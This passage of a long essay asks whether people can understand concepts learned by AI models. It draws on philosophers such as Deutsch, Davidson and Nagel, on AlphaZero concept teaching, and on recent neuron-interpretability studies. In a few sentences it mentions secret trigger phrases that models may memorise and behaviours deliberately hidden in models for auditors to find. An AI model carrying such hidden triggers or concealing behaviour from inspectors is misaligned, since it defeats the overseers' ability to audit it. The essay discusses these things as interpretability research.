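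Deutsch concludes that no explanation is fundamentally beyond human understanding. He thinks a chicken can't learn quantum computing because it has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain is big enough to hold that knowledge, though only some form of surgery could put it there. If an alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a human brain could store only 100 gigabytes, people could in principle enlarge their brains.

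Few computer scientists would object to the first two steps, but the third is less secure. In a discussion of the online post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, which quotes the book, one commenter points out that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory and accepts any program, while a person has neither. Another replies that people can create more memory as they need it. That is a reasonable answer about memory, but nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program, so the brain's built-in structure might still rule out some ways of thinking.

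The book has a second argument, which the post quotes. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory. If the limit is of some other kind, he says, then the world is not explicable, and to believe that is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". This doesn't follow. Quantum theory isn't supernatural, even though chimpanzees can't understand it. Similarly, something that people could never explain might still have an explanation that other minds understood. Deutsch can rule this out only by assuming that people can understand every explanation, which is the claim he set out to prove.

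### Calculating without understanding

Deutsch's first argument also depends on what it means to understand something. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every calculation in a language model. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 14 billion additions and multiplications per token, or more than 440 years at one per second. The person might then have worked out that the model's next word after a sentence about Dallas is "Austin", but they would know less about why the model produced that word than someone who had spent a minute reading about its intermediate step from Dallas to Texas.

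A commenter on the post makes the same objection using a mathematical function that grows enormously fast. With unlimited paper and time, he could probably calculate one of its values, but he couldn't fit the result into his picture of the world or do anything else with it. Another commenter compares the person with the pencil to the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language. If anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man and rules.

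Simulating a model's computation by hand does not amount to understanding it. It also doesn't help much with prediction, since the person learns what the model will do only by carrying out the whole computation.

A third commenter defends Deutsch by noting that he doesn't equate universal computation with universal explanation. In his book, he describes being a "universal explainer" as a further ability, which he thinks humans acquired in a single jump. But he also writes that "we have little explanation" of this and similar attributes, and he only tentatively assumes that they come together. The argument from computation is therefore incomplete. Turing proved that one machine can simulate any other, but nobody has proved anything similar about explanation.

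### Whether a million years is too long

Deutsch's claim is about what is possible in principle, so a concept that took people a million years to understand would still count as within reach. This way of counting is more sensible if the time is needed to discover the concept than if it is needed to learn it once it is known. People took thousands of years to develop calculus, but a student can now learn it in months. If a model has already made a discovery that would have taken people a million years, people may be able to learn it from the model quite quickly.

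A concept that took a million years to *learn* would be another matter, because nobody would live long enough. Passing the work on wouldn't help, since each generation would first have to learn what the previous one knew. People could divide the work only if each of them could summarise a part of the concept for the others. For someone who has to decide this year whether to release a model, such a concept would be as inaccessible in practice as one no human could ever learn.

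Brain implants raise a similar difficulty. One commenter accepts that a gradually enhanced version of himself could come to understand anything, but says that this future self might not be able to explain it to him now, just as he couldn't explain to his kindergarten self how a branch of advanced algebra applies to semiconductors. So even if Deutsch is right about people's distant descendants, that wouldn't help safety inspectors today.

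### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether talk of completely alien thought makes sense. Some philosophers hold that people organise their experience with a "conceptual scheme", a system of categories, and that two cultures or periods may have schemes too different for either to express the other's beliefs. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson assumed that a completely different scheme would come with a language nobody could translate into ours, then asked what could show that it was a language at all.

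Davidson rejected the suggestion that a conceptual scheme organises the world or experience, because organising requires separate things to organise. You can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but it makes no sense to organise the closet and not its contents. If aliens organise their experience, it must contain separate events, such as losing a button or feeling warm, which we can pick out only by familiar principles. A language that organised such events would be very much like our own.

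Another suggestion is that the alien scheme fits all the possible evidence. Davidson thought this meant only that the scheme is true, so an alien scheme would be one that is largely true but untranslatable. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a foreign language to produce statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded from this that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation, so we can't make sense of "true but untranslatable".

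Davidson also considered a case in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

Hernández Iglesias objects in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that Davidson's principle conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. For example, nobody could have described the immune system in the English of 1700 without first adding new concepts to it.

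Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it rules out only a total failure of translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of alien concepts requires only a partial failure, since the machine may share many other concepts with people. Davidson accepts that a language may have simple terms with no equivalent in another, and that people can make sense of such gaps if most translation succeeds. A few untranslatable concepts in a model that people could otherwise read would be gaps of this kind.

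Davidson had a separate argument about partial failure of translation. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, a similar type. He may have misidentified the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. Davidson argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume they are right about most things. After that, no evidence can force us to say that a remaining difference is in their concepts rather than their beliefs. He concluded that we could never judge that others had concepts "radically different from our own". This conclusion is about what we could know, so alien concepts might still exist without our being able to identify them.

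Researchers also have much more evidence about a model than Davidson's interpreter has about a speaker, because they can change its internal activations and see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property such as "Texas":

- The pattern carries enough information about Texas for a separate program to learn to detect the property from it.
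- The model does worse at its task if researchers remove that information.
- Researchers can make the model mistake another input for one about Texas by inserting the information there.

The experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" was a test of the third kind. But all three conditions refer to a particular property, and researchers who can't say what the property is can't collect examples of it to train the detector. They can still find that an unlabelled pattern affects the output, but this alone doesn't tell them whether the pattern is an alien concept or a mixture of familiar ones. So Davidson's doubt is still relevant to models in practice, though it doesn't show that they have no alien concepts.

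Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, is more pessimistic about translation and uses an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". A linguist can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or the position it is sitting in. Similarly, an image model that has seen wolves only in snow may use the label "wolf" for snow. Demichelis concludes that people will never fully explain the rules such systems follow. But snow is a familiar concept and researchers did discover the mistake, so the example shows that translation can be uncertain, not that some concepts are impossible to translate.

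### Limits built into the mind

Colin McGinn argued for a definite limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are a normal part of nature. McGinn thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We observe experiences only through introspection and brain mechanisms only through the senses. He argues that scientific theories can't connect the two, because they explain what we perceive by extending concepts that also come from perception. In *Concepts of the Physical World*, he similarly describes our conception of the physical world as "inescapably perceptual".

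This seems to underestimate how far people can extend their concepts, as mathematicians do with five-dimensional spaces. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument has little bearing on concepts in trained models. To explain a model's behaviour, researchers have to connect its numbers with its outputs, both of which they can read, but they don't have to connect either with an experience.

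*What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) argued that a bat's experience may involve facts that human concepts can't express. But a biologist can explain how bats catch moths by echolocation without knowing what echolocation feels like. Someone predicting a model's behaviour needs the same kind of explanation of how the model works.

Noam Chomsky made a more general argument in *Reflections on Language* (1975). He distinguished problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first raised. He argued that children learn languages quickly from limited evidence because they are born with a mental structure that suits certain grammars, and that the same structure makes other possible languages hard to learn. He thought our ability to form scientific theories had similar strengths and limits. He often compared us to rats, which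 can learn complicated mazes but not one where they must turn right at every prime-numbered junction.

People plausibly find some concepts much easier than others. Gradient descent may favour different ones, so a concept that people find very hard could be easy for a model to learn. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which is a reason to expect a large overlap between their concepts and ours, but this reason doesn't apply to a model trained on protein structures.

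However, what comes naturally to people is a poor guide to what they can learn. Nobody is born able to solve the prime-number maze, but someone who has learned arithmetic can solve it by counting junctions. A long lack of progress isn't strong evidence of a mystery either. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine a world of seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that something like this had been true for almost all of human existence. People had the ability, he said, but their culture kept them from using it.

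### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel answered Davidson more directly, arguing against the view that everything that exists must be conceivable to us. Nagel's main example, as Edward explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009), is people who never pass the mental age of nine. They can't understand many truths that others can, such as those of advanced mathematics. Nagel thought there could also be beings whose minds were similarly far above ours, and who understood things we never could.

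If everyone in the world had a permanent mental age of nine, one of them could still say, meaningfully and correctly, that there may be truths none of them can ever understand. So the argument that some concepts may be beyond any human mind doesn't require an example of such a concept, which nobody could give.

Edward objects that Nagel explains why his own view is natural but never discusses Davidson's reasons for rejecting it, such as the appeal to Tarski. The objection is fair, but it doesn't save Davidson's argument. If that argument would lead the nine-year-olds to conclude that no truth was beyond them, it must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

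Deutsch's theory is a more serious challenge to Nagel because it implies that minds don't keep improving without end. A basic pocket calculator can't run a spreadsheet, but a universal computer can be improved only by making it faster or adding memory. If understanding has a similar threshold and ordinary adults have crossed it, superior beings can't occupy a higher level. Neither Nagel's example nor Deutsch's theory establishes whether such a threshold exists. The two may also disagree less than they seem to, since Edward reads Nagel's "us" as excluding anyone whose mental faculties have dramatically improved, while Deutsch includes people with enhanced brains.

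Edward's own example suggests that the dispute focuses too much on concepts. In it, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and both players use the board to try to explain how. The child knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are, but can't follow the explanation. Further tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases.

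This also answers an objection Daniel Dennett made to McGinn. Dennett pointed out that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, while people do understand the questions that supposedly defeat them. But Edward's child fully understands the question too.

Edward uses the example to defend Davidson, who could accept that people will never understand some truths even though their language can express all of them. Even a trained model with no alien concepts might combine familiar ones in ways that people could never follow, much as experts failed on Halford's problem with five interacting variables. Proving that everything in a model is translatable would therefore not prove explanatory optimism.

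### What a precise principle would need

Nobody can yet prove or refute explanatory optimism, because its main terms are too vague. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for a definition of an explanatory complexity class, and for a theory on which some intelligences can understand and explain any other in the same class. The definition can't be "whatever people can explain", since that would make explanatory optimism true by definition. If the class included every possible intelligence, explanatory optimism would be as ambitious as Deutsch's claim. The theory would also need to say what it takes for one intelligence to explain another, and the example of calculating by hand shows that reproducing the other's outputs is not enough.

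A definition of "human-understandable" has to limit time and tools, decide whether a person with a brain implant still counts as human for this purpose, and specify how many people must understand. Deutsch is convinced by the "many worlds" explanation of quantum mechanics, but very few other physicists are, and Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* asks whether something that convinces almost nobody else is really an explanation. It may be better to test what people can do than whether they feel convinced. For example, someone could count as having learned a machine concept if they can predict when it will be active on new inputs and how changing it will affect the output.

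The weak principle also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of the variation in a model's behaviour that people can explain. But an explanation could account for nearly all the variation and still miss a rare catastrophe, so a measure meant for safety would have to give more weight to the behaviour that could do the most harm.

With these terms defined, researchers could test individual concepts. Suppose a concept counts as alien if no trained researcher with ordinary software could learn it within five years. A single success would show that the concept is not alien. Repeated failures would be harder to interpret, because a better teacher might succeed with the next student.

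## What people have been able to learn from inside models

The best-known attempt to teach people concepts from inside a model comes from chess. People have studied the game for centuries, so an idea that strikes the best players as new probably is new. AlphaZero plays better than any human and learned without seeing a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

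### Finding a concept without a name

Researchers usually look for a concept in a model by collecting labelled examples, such as chess positions where the king is safe and positions where it isn't. This works only for concepts people already have. Schut and colleagues instead used the choices AlphaZero makes when it explores possible continuations before each move and picks one. They assumed that some concept explained each choice and that the concept corresponded to a direction in the network's activations.

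To find the direction, they recorded the activations at each step of the preferred line and of several rejected ones. They then looked for a list of numbers, *v*, that satisfied this condition at every step:

*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

*z*<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations in the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> for those in a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The list (0, 1, 0) scores 5 against 3, so it satisfies the inequality. Many other lists do too, so the researchers looked for the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall.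 For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers first tested a version of the method on concepts people already have. In one late layer, the conditions held for about 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, for 92% when it was a strategic theme from a standard set of puzzles, and for 76% when it was a measure that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to judge a position.

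Researchers searched for new concepts only in chess positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one, so finding the best move in these positions probably required something AlphaZero learned late in training.

The next two stages eliminated most of the candidates. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time in positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it to copy the finished program's preferences in some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

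The second stage tested each concept for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games, and extracted basic directions from the activations that each group produced. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt its vector more accurately than the human directions did, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

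The novelty test is rather indirect, since it compares two sets of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. It can't show that no human player has ever had the idea, and the grandmasters were better placed to judge that.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to solve the puzzles. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, but no explanation in words. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

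Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, without saying which player is which. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles in each phase, which was 12 for three players and 16 for the fourth.

| Player | Score before | Score after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
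| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If every puzzle were an independent trial, a gap this large would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred.

Factors other than luck could also explain some of the gain. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two tests, although they made that comparison for the student networks. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a more general lesson, such as that the natural-looking move in these puzzles is usually wrong. The later puzzles may also have been easier, since difficulty varied. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they had limited time and often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written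 comments before choosing a different one. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, calls the human study preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems fair.

In one puzzle, White wants a bishop on e3, and the grandmaster put it there at once. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the diagonal, to g5, where it tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. Black's pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the king's defence and, in one continuation, lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards. Teaching failed for another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. A player who had found AlphaZero's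 move in one of those puzzles before the lesson missed it in another afterwards.

The grandmasters could discuss all this in ordinary chess vocabulary, such as space, weak pawns and active pieces. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in its priorities. It puts less weight on material and on getting the king to safety early, and it switches more readily between the two sides of the board. So the players may have learned new ways of combining and ranking familiar concepts. The study is decent evidence that people can learn from a machine's discoveries, but it gives little evidence about whether they can learn concepts that aren't built from familiar ones.

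The chess study was also close to the easiest possible case. The students were among the best players in the world, and chess has fixed rules and a board of 64 squares. The researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. That is a reasonable way to choose what to teach the players, though a network's success doesn't guarantee a person's.

### New words for machine concepts

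Nobody named the concept behind the bishop move. Been Kim, one of the chess researchers, has since argued for naming such concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that interpretability is a problem of communication between parties whose concepts differ, and that the way to solve it is to coin words.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that familiar words mislead. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has examined. They also think that words settle at a sensible level of detail because they have to be useful. "Doomscroll" caught on, while a word for the exact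 arrangement of the chairs around one table never would. Words can also be combined to make new ones, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

In preliminary experiments, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model converts each word it reads into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. The researchers trained only the new words' embeddings and left the model's existing weights unchanged. Two of the words conveyed human concepts to the model: the length of an answer and variety among answers. The researchers defined these words with preference data, which record which of two answers is better, and prompts containing them then produced the intended kinds of answer. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and using it in prompts gave the researchers some idea of what the model rates highly.

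People learn a concept from the machine only through this third word. The other two are useful for giving instructions but don't bear on what people can learn.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming a concept doesn't teach it, and that a new word succeeds only if its concept is within the learner's reach. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. If the "M" concept of sentiment lies outside that zone, researchers would have a word for something they still didn't understand. If it lies inside, they can learn it from examples, as the grandmasters did, and then use the word instead of repeating a paragraph each time.

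Hewitt and colleagues allow that people may be able to describe any new concept by combining existing words, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses without a word for "house". This concession matters more than they suggest, because if every machine concept had a description in ordinary language, however clumsy, the obstacle would be the description's length, and people can learn through years of study to treat a long description as a single chunk. Hewitt and colleagues also describe AlphaZero's concepts as "alien, but learnable", although a concept that people can learn isn't alien under the definition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use.

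### Whether different learners find the same concepts

The chess study dealt with concepts just beyond the best human players, so it doesn't show what happens with concepts far beyond them. In *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reported a guess from Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, about how a model's skill affects how easy it is to understand. Very simple models are easy to understand, and better ones are harder because their concepts are muddled. As models approach human skill, their concepts would become crisp and resemble ours, making the models easier to understand again. Beyond human skill, the concepts would become less and less familiar, and the models would keep getting harder to understand.

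The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in 2021, is more hopeful. To predict a planet's orbit, an astronomer needs the mass and position of its star but not the position of every atom in it. Wentworth claims that most of the world is like this, so a short summary of a thing captures nearly everything that matters at a distance. He also claims that human concepts are largely such summaries, and that a wide range of other learners would arrive at the same ones because the world, rather than the learner, determines which summaries work. If he is right, the last part of Olah's curve might fall only slightly.

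AlphaZero offers some support for the idea that models can arrive at human concepts independently. Schut and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both mention earlier research that found counterparts of human chess concepts, such as king safety, in networks of this kind. AlphaZero had no human games to copy them from. But a game with a few fixed rules and a single goal pushes every strong player towards the same ideas, and most of life lacks such rules and goals. Language models are weaker evidence still, because they learn from text that people wrote and could have picked up our concepts there without finding them in the world.

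One difficulty for the hypothesis is that the right summary depends on who uses it. A star's mass and position are enough to calculate an orbit around it, but an astronomer who studies flares needs to know much more about the star. A learner with finer senses or more computing power can use details that people have always ignored. Finzi and colleagues' measure of structure likewise depends on the observer's computing power. Even if learners share all their basic concepts, some may build further concepts that others never reach.

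Hewitt and colleagues respond to a related view they call automatic convergence, which holds that human and machine concepts have grown more alike as models improve and that larger models will close whatever gap remains. They grant that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen again once machines pass them, roughly as in the last part of Olah's curve. One reason is that people don't know how to do what only superhuman machines can do. That is true today, but the grandmasters' results suggest it could change.

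How readable a model is depends on the reader's tools as well as on the model, but Olah's curve leaves the tools out. A model could look muddled because nobody knew how to examine it. In October 2026, one of Olah's former collaborators argued that this had happened.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

At OpenAI, Nick Cammarata and his colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that was the standard test subject in early interpretability research. They could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. One neuron elsewhere in the network became famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attribute such cases to superposition, which is largely why they now train sparse autoencoders instead of reading neurons directly.

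Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published with the interpretability company Goodfire and calls a working hypothesis, he blames the trouble with InceptionV1 on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the design, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller versions drew coarser distinctions but didn't pack unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. He now sees the cat and car neuron as a detector for a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

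For his language-model figures, he counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activation. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main function and another 7% had two related functions, while 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure. The 2023 result isn't directly comparable with the Qwen3-32B audits because the models, tools and standards have all changed.

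Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. This explanation is plausible when someone has tracked the neuron's development, but risky otherwise, because an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included.

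One test of a neuron's description is whether it lets someone predict what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. A second model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the alternative was random text, which is much easier to rule out than text similar to what activates the neuron. Models also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons. But since a model made the predictions, nobody yet knows how well people would do with the same descriptions. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several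 unrelated roles.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining both what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output. One neuron it describes responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect is consistent even though its inputs seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

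Being able to read individual neurons would not make a whole model readable, because a model uses too many of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues tested a model whose neurons are divided into groups, only some of which are used for each token. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected groups, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by independent researchers, found that this model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, if one also counts a group that is always switched on. It repeated the measurement on 23 models with the same allowance for loss, and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but more neurons in total. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone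 who spent ten seconds on each of those 286,000 neurons would need 33 days without sleep to get through a single token.

According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and the 90% could both be true, because they measure different things. A mechanic could correctly label nine out of ten parts of an engine without knowing how it runs. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

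If the figures for these labels hold up, a person can grasp the role of most parts of a language model from a sentence or two. That favours the weaker form of explanatory optimism, at least for single parts. The muddled stretch of Olah's curve may have come partly from poor designs and poor tools. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of weights, so readability doesn't seem to fall with size alone. It may still fall as models surpass people, but language models are a poor test of that as long as most of what they know comes from us.

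*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than a program trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, but people already had descriptions of those behaviours.

### Actually smart Hans

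Clever Hans was a German horse of the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. It stopped tapping when it saw its questioners relax, which they did without noticing when it reached the right number. Machine-learning researchers use its name for models that get the right answer from an incidental cue, such as models that identified fish by the fishermen's fingers.

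In a 2024 paper on neural networks in science, the philosopher Florian Boge describes the opposite danger, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network might succeed because it has found a real regularity that people cannot identify. Scientists would then have correct predictions but no new understanding of what they were predicting. Timo Freiesleben, who has reviewed the evidence on what networks learn, likewise concludes that they may use non-human concepts as well as human ones. He also found evidence against the idea that human concepts sit in individual neurons. The recent work on neurons calls that finding into question but does not affect his conclusion about non-human concepts.

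Andrew Ilyas and colleagues produced good evidence for such regularities in 2019. They altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer, so the dog was labelled "cat", and trained a new network on the results. To a person, the labels looked wrong. Yet the new network recognised unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Hewitt and colleagues have altered images like these in mind when they predict that some of what machines do will stay beyond human reasoning.

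The experiment shows that people can't see the patterns, but they might still be able to understand them. People can't see radio waves either, yet astronomers understand them well because instruments turn them into something visible. Perhaps nobody will manage this for the patterns in the photographs, but we can't tell from the experiment.

### Concepts that never reach a paper

If models contain concepts that people can't learn, most of the studies above would have had trouble detecting them. The chess researchers discarded 97.6% of their candidates before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. Many of those were probably useless, since the method also finds ideas that apply to only one position. Others may have been important to AlphaZero and hard to teach, and the filter can't distinguish these from the useless ones.

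In language models, concepts that people don't have could be among the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata couldn't explain, or 20,000 to 40,000 per million. They could also be part of what neurons with familiar labels represent. When Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, the simulation repaired about 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired, measured only on strong activations. The remaining 27% may reflect sloppy descriptions, but it could also be a part of the concept that people don't have, and a reader who sees the label "sentiment" has no reason to look for it.

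Researchers are also more likely to publish features that people understand. A feature that means "Texas" makes a better illustration than a direction that affects the output in some way nobody can describe, and a researcher with a deadline will usually skip the latter. So the lack of well-documented alien concepts is weak evidence that models don't have any.

Selection can also make networks look more tangled than they are. The neuron for cats and cars became famous because it was so strange. Cammarata says much the same about the circuit that he and Olah first used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He says it was the only such circuit they showed, and the only one he ever saw. This one odd example persuaded many people, including him, that networks were tangled throughout.

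Researchers could remove much of the bias in both directions by choosing neurons at random before anyone has tried to name them, and by reporting every failure. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of the 90% claim, which could be a step towards this. The failures would be the most interesting part. Researchers could try hard to teach experts the unexplained neurons whose removal damages a model most, this time with a comparison group. They might also let the experts question the model, as Schut and colleagues suggest for chess.

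## Whether a model can be explained completely

People could learn every concept inside a model and still be unable to explain everything it does, because they would also have to show how the concepts work together. Researchers have attempted complete explanations of networks with as few as 10 weights. How well they have succeeded depends on what a complete explanation has to include.

### Four meanings of "complete"

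An explanation of a model may cover every input the model could receive or every component inside it, or it may reproduce every output exactly. It may instead cover only what matters for a particular purpose.

Even for a very simple model, an explanation can be correct about every decision without fully describing the computation. Suppose a loan model computes a score for each applicant and refuses anyone who scores below zero. The people below zero are exactly those who have a debt and no job, and everyone else scores well above zero. A few stray weights also shift each score by up to 0.001. "It refuses people with a debt and no job" is correct for every possible applicant, although it ignores the stray weights and can't be used to calculate anyone's score. That is enough for an applicant who wants to know the reason for a refusal, but an engineer trying to shrink the model might need the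 details it leaves out.

In *Dmitry's Koan*, the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob writes, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." He illustrates this with an extreme example, in which someone explains a large language model as a table of which word tends to follow each short sequence of words. The table does well on a common measure, the share of the model's improvement over random guessing that an explanation accounts for. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. If the table reduced this to 6 bits and the real model to 3, the table would account for 76% of the improvement, yet it would write nonsense. Vaintrob points out that such a table predicts text worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

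At the other extreme, an explanation would have to account for all the noise in a model, which nobody wants to do. Some of the noise comes from the training data, which contains accidents and is only a sample of what the world could have produced. Some comes from the random weights that training starts with. A network also often has to approximate a smooth curve with straight pieces, so its outputs are slightly off even when its method is sound.

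Vaintrob thinks that even explaining everything that improves a model's predictions is too much. A network that recognises handwritten digits may need only a tenth of its capacity for general rules and use the rest to memorise confusing examples, each of which improves the loss a little. A language model may also memorise a quotation from obscure fan fiction that a few dozen websites repeat. He would summarise such things in a sentence ("the model knows some quotations of this kind") instead of explaining each one. That is sensible for most purposes, but a network can also memorise a secret trigger phrase, and an inspector looking for one could leave it out by following this advice.

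### Adding numbers around a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of a network that became a standard example of one explained thoroughly. The network had roughly 227,000 weights and did addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so a computer can check the network on all of them.

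The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and uses the sines and cosines of the two angles to find the angle of the sum. It then scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer at that angle scores highest. Neighbouring answers on a circle get almost the same score, so the network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders. Only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula involving just one circle.

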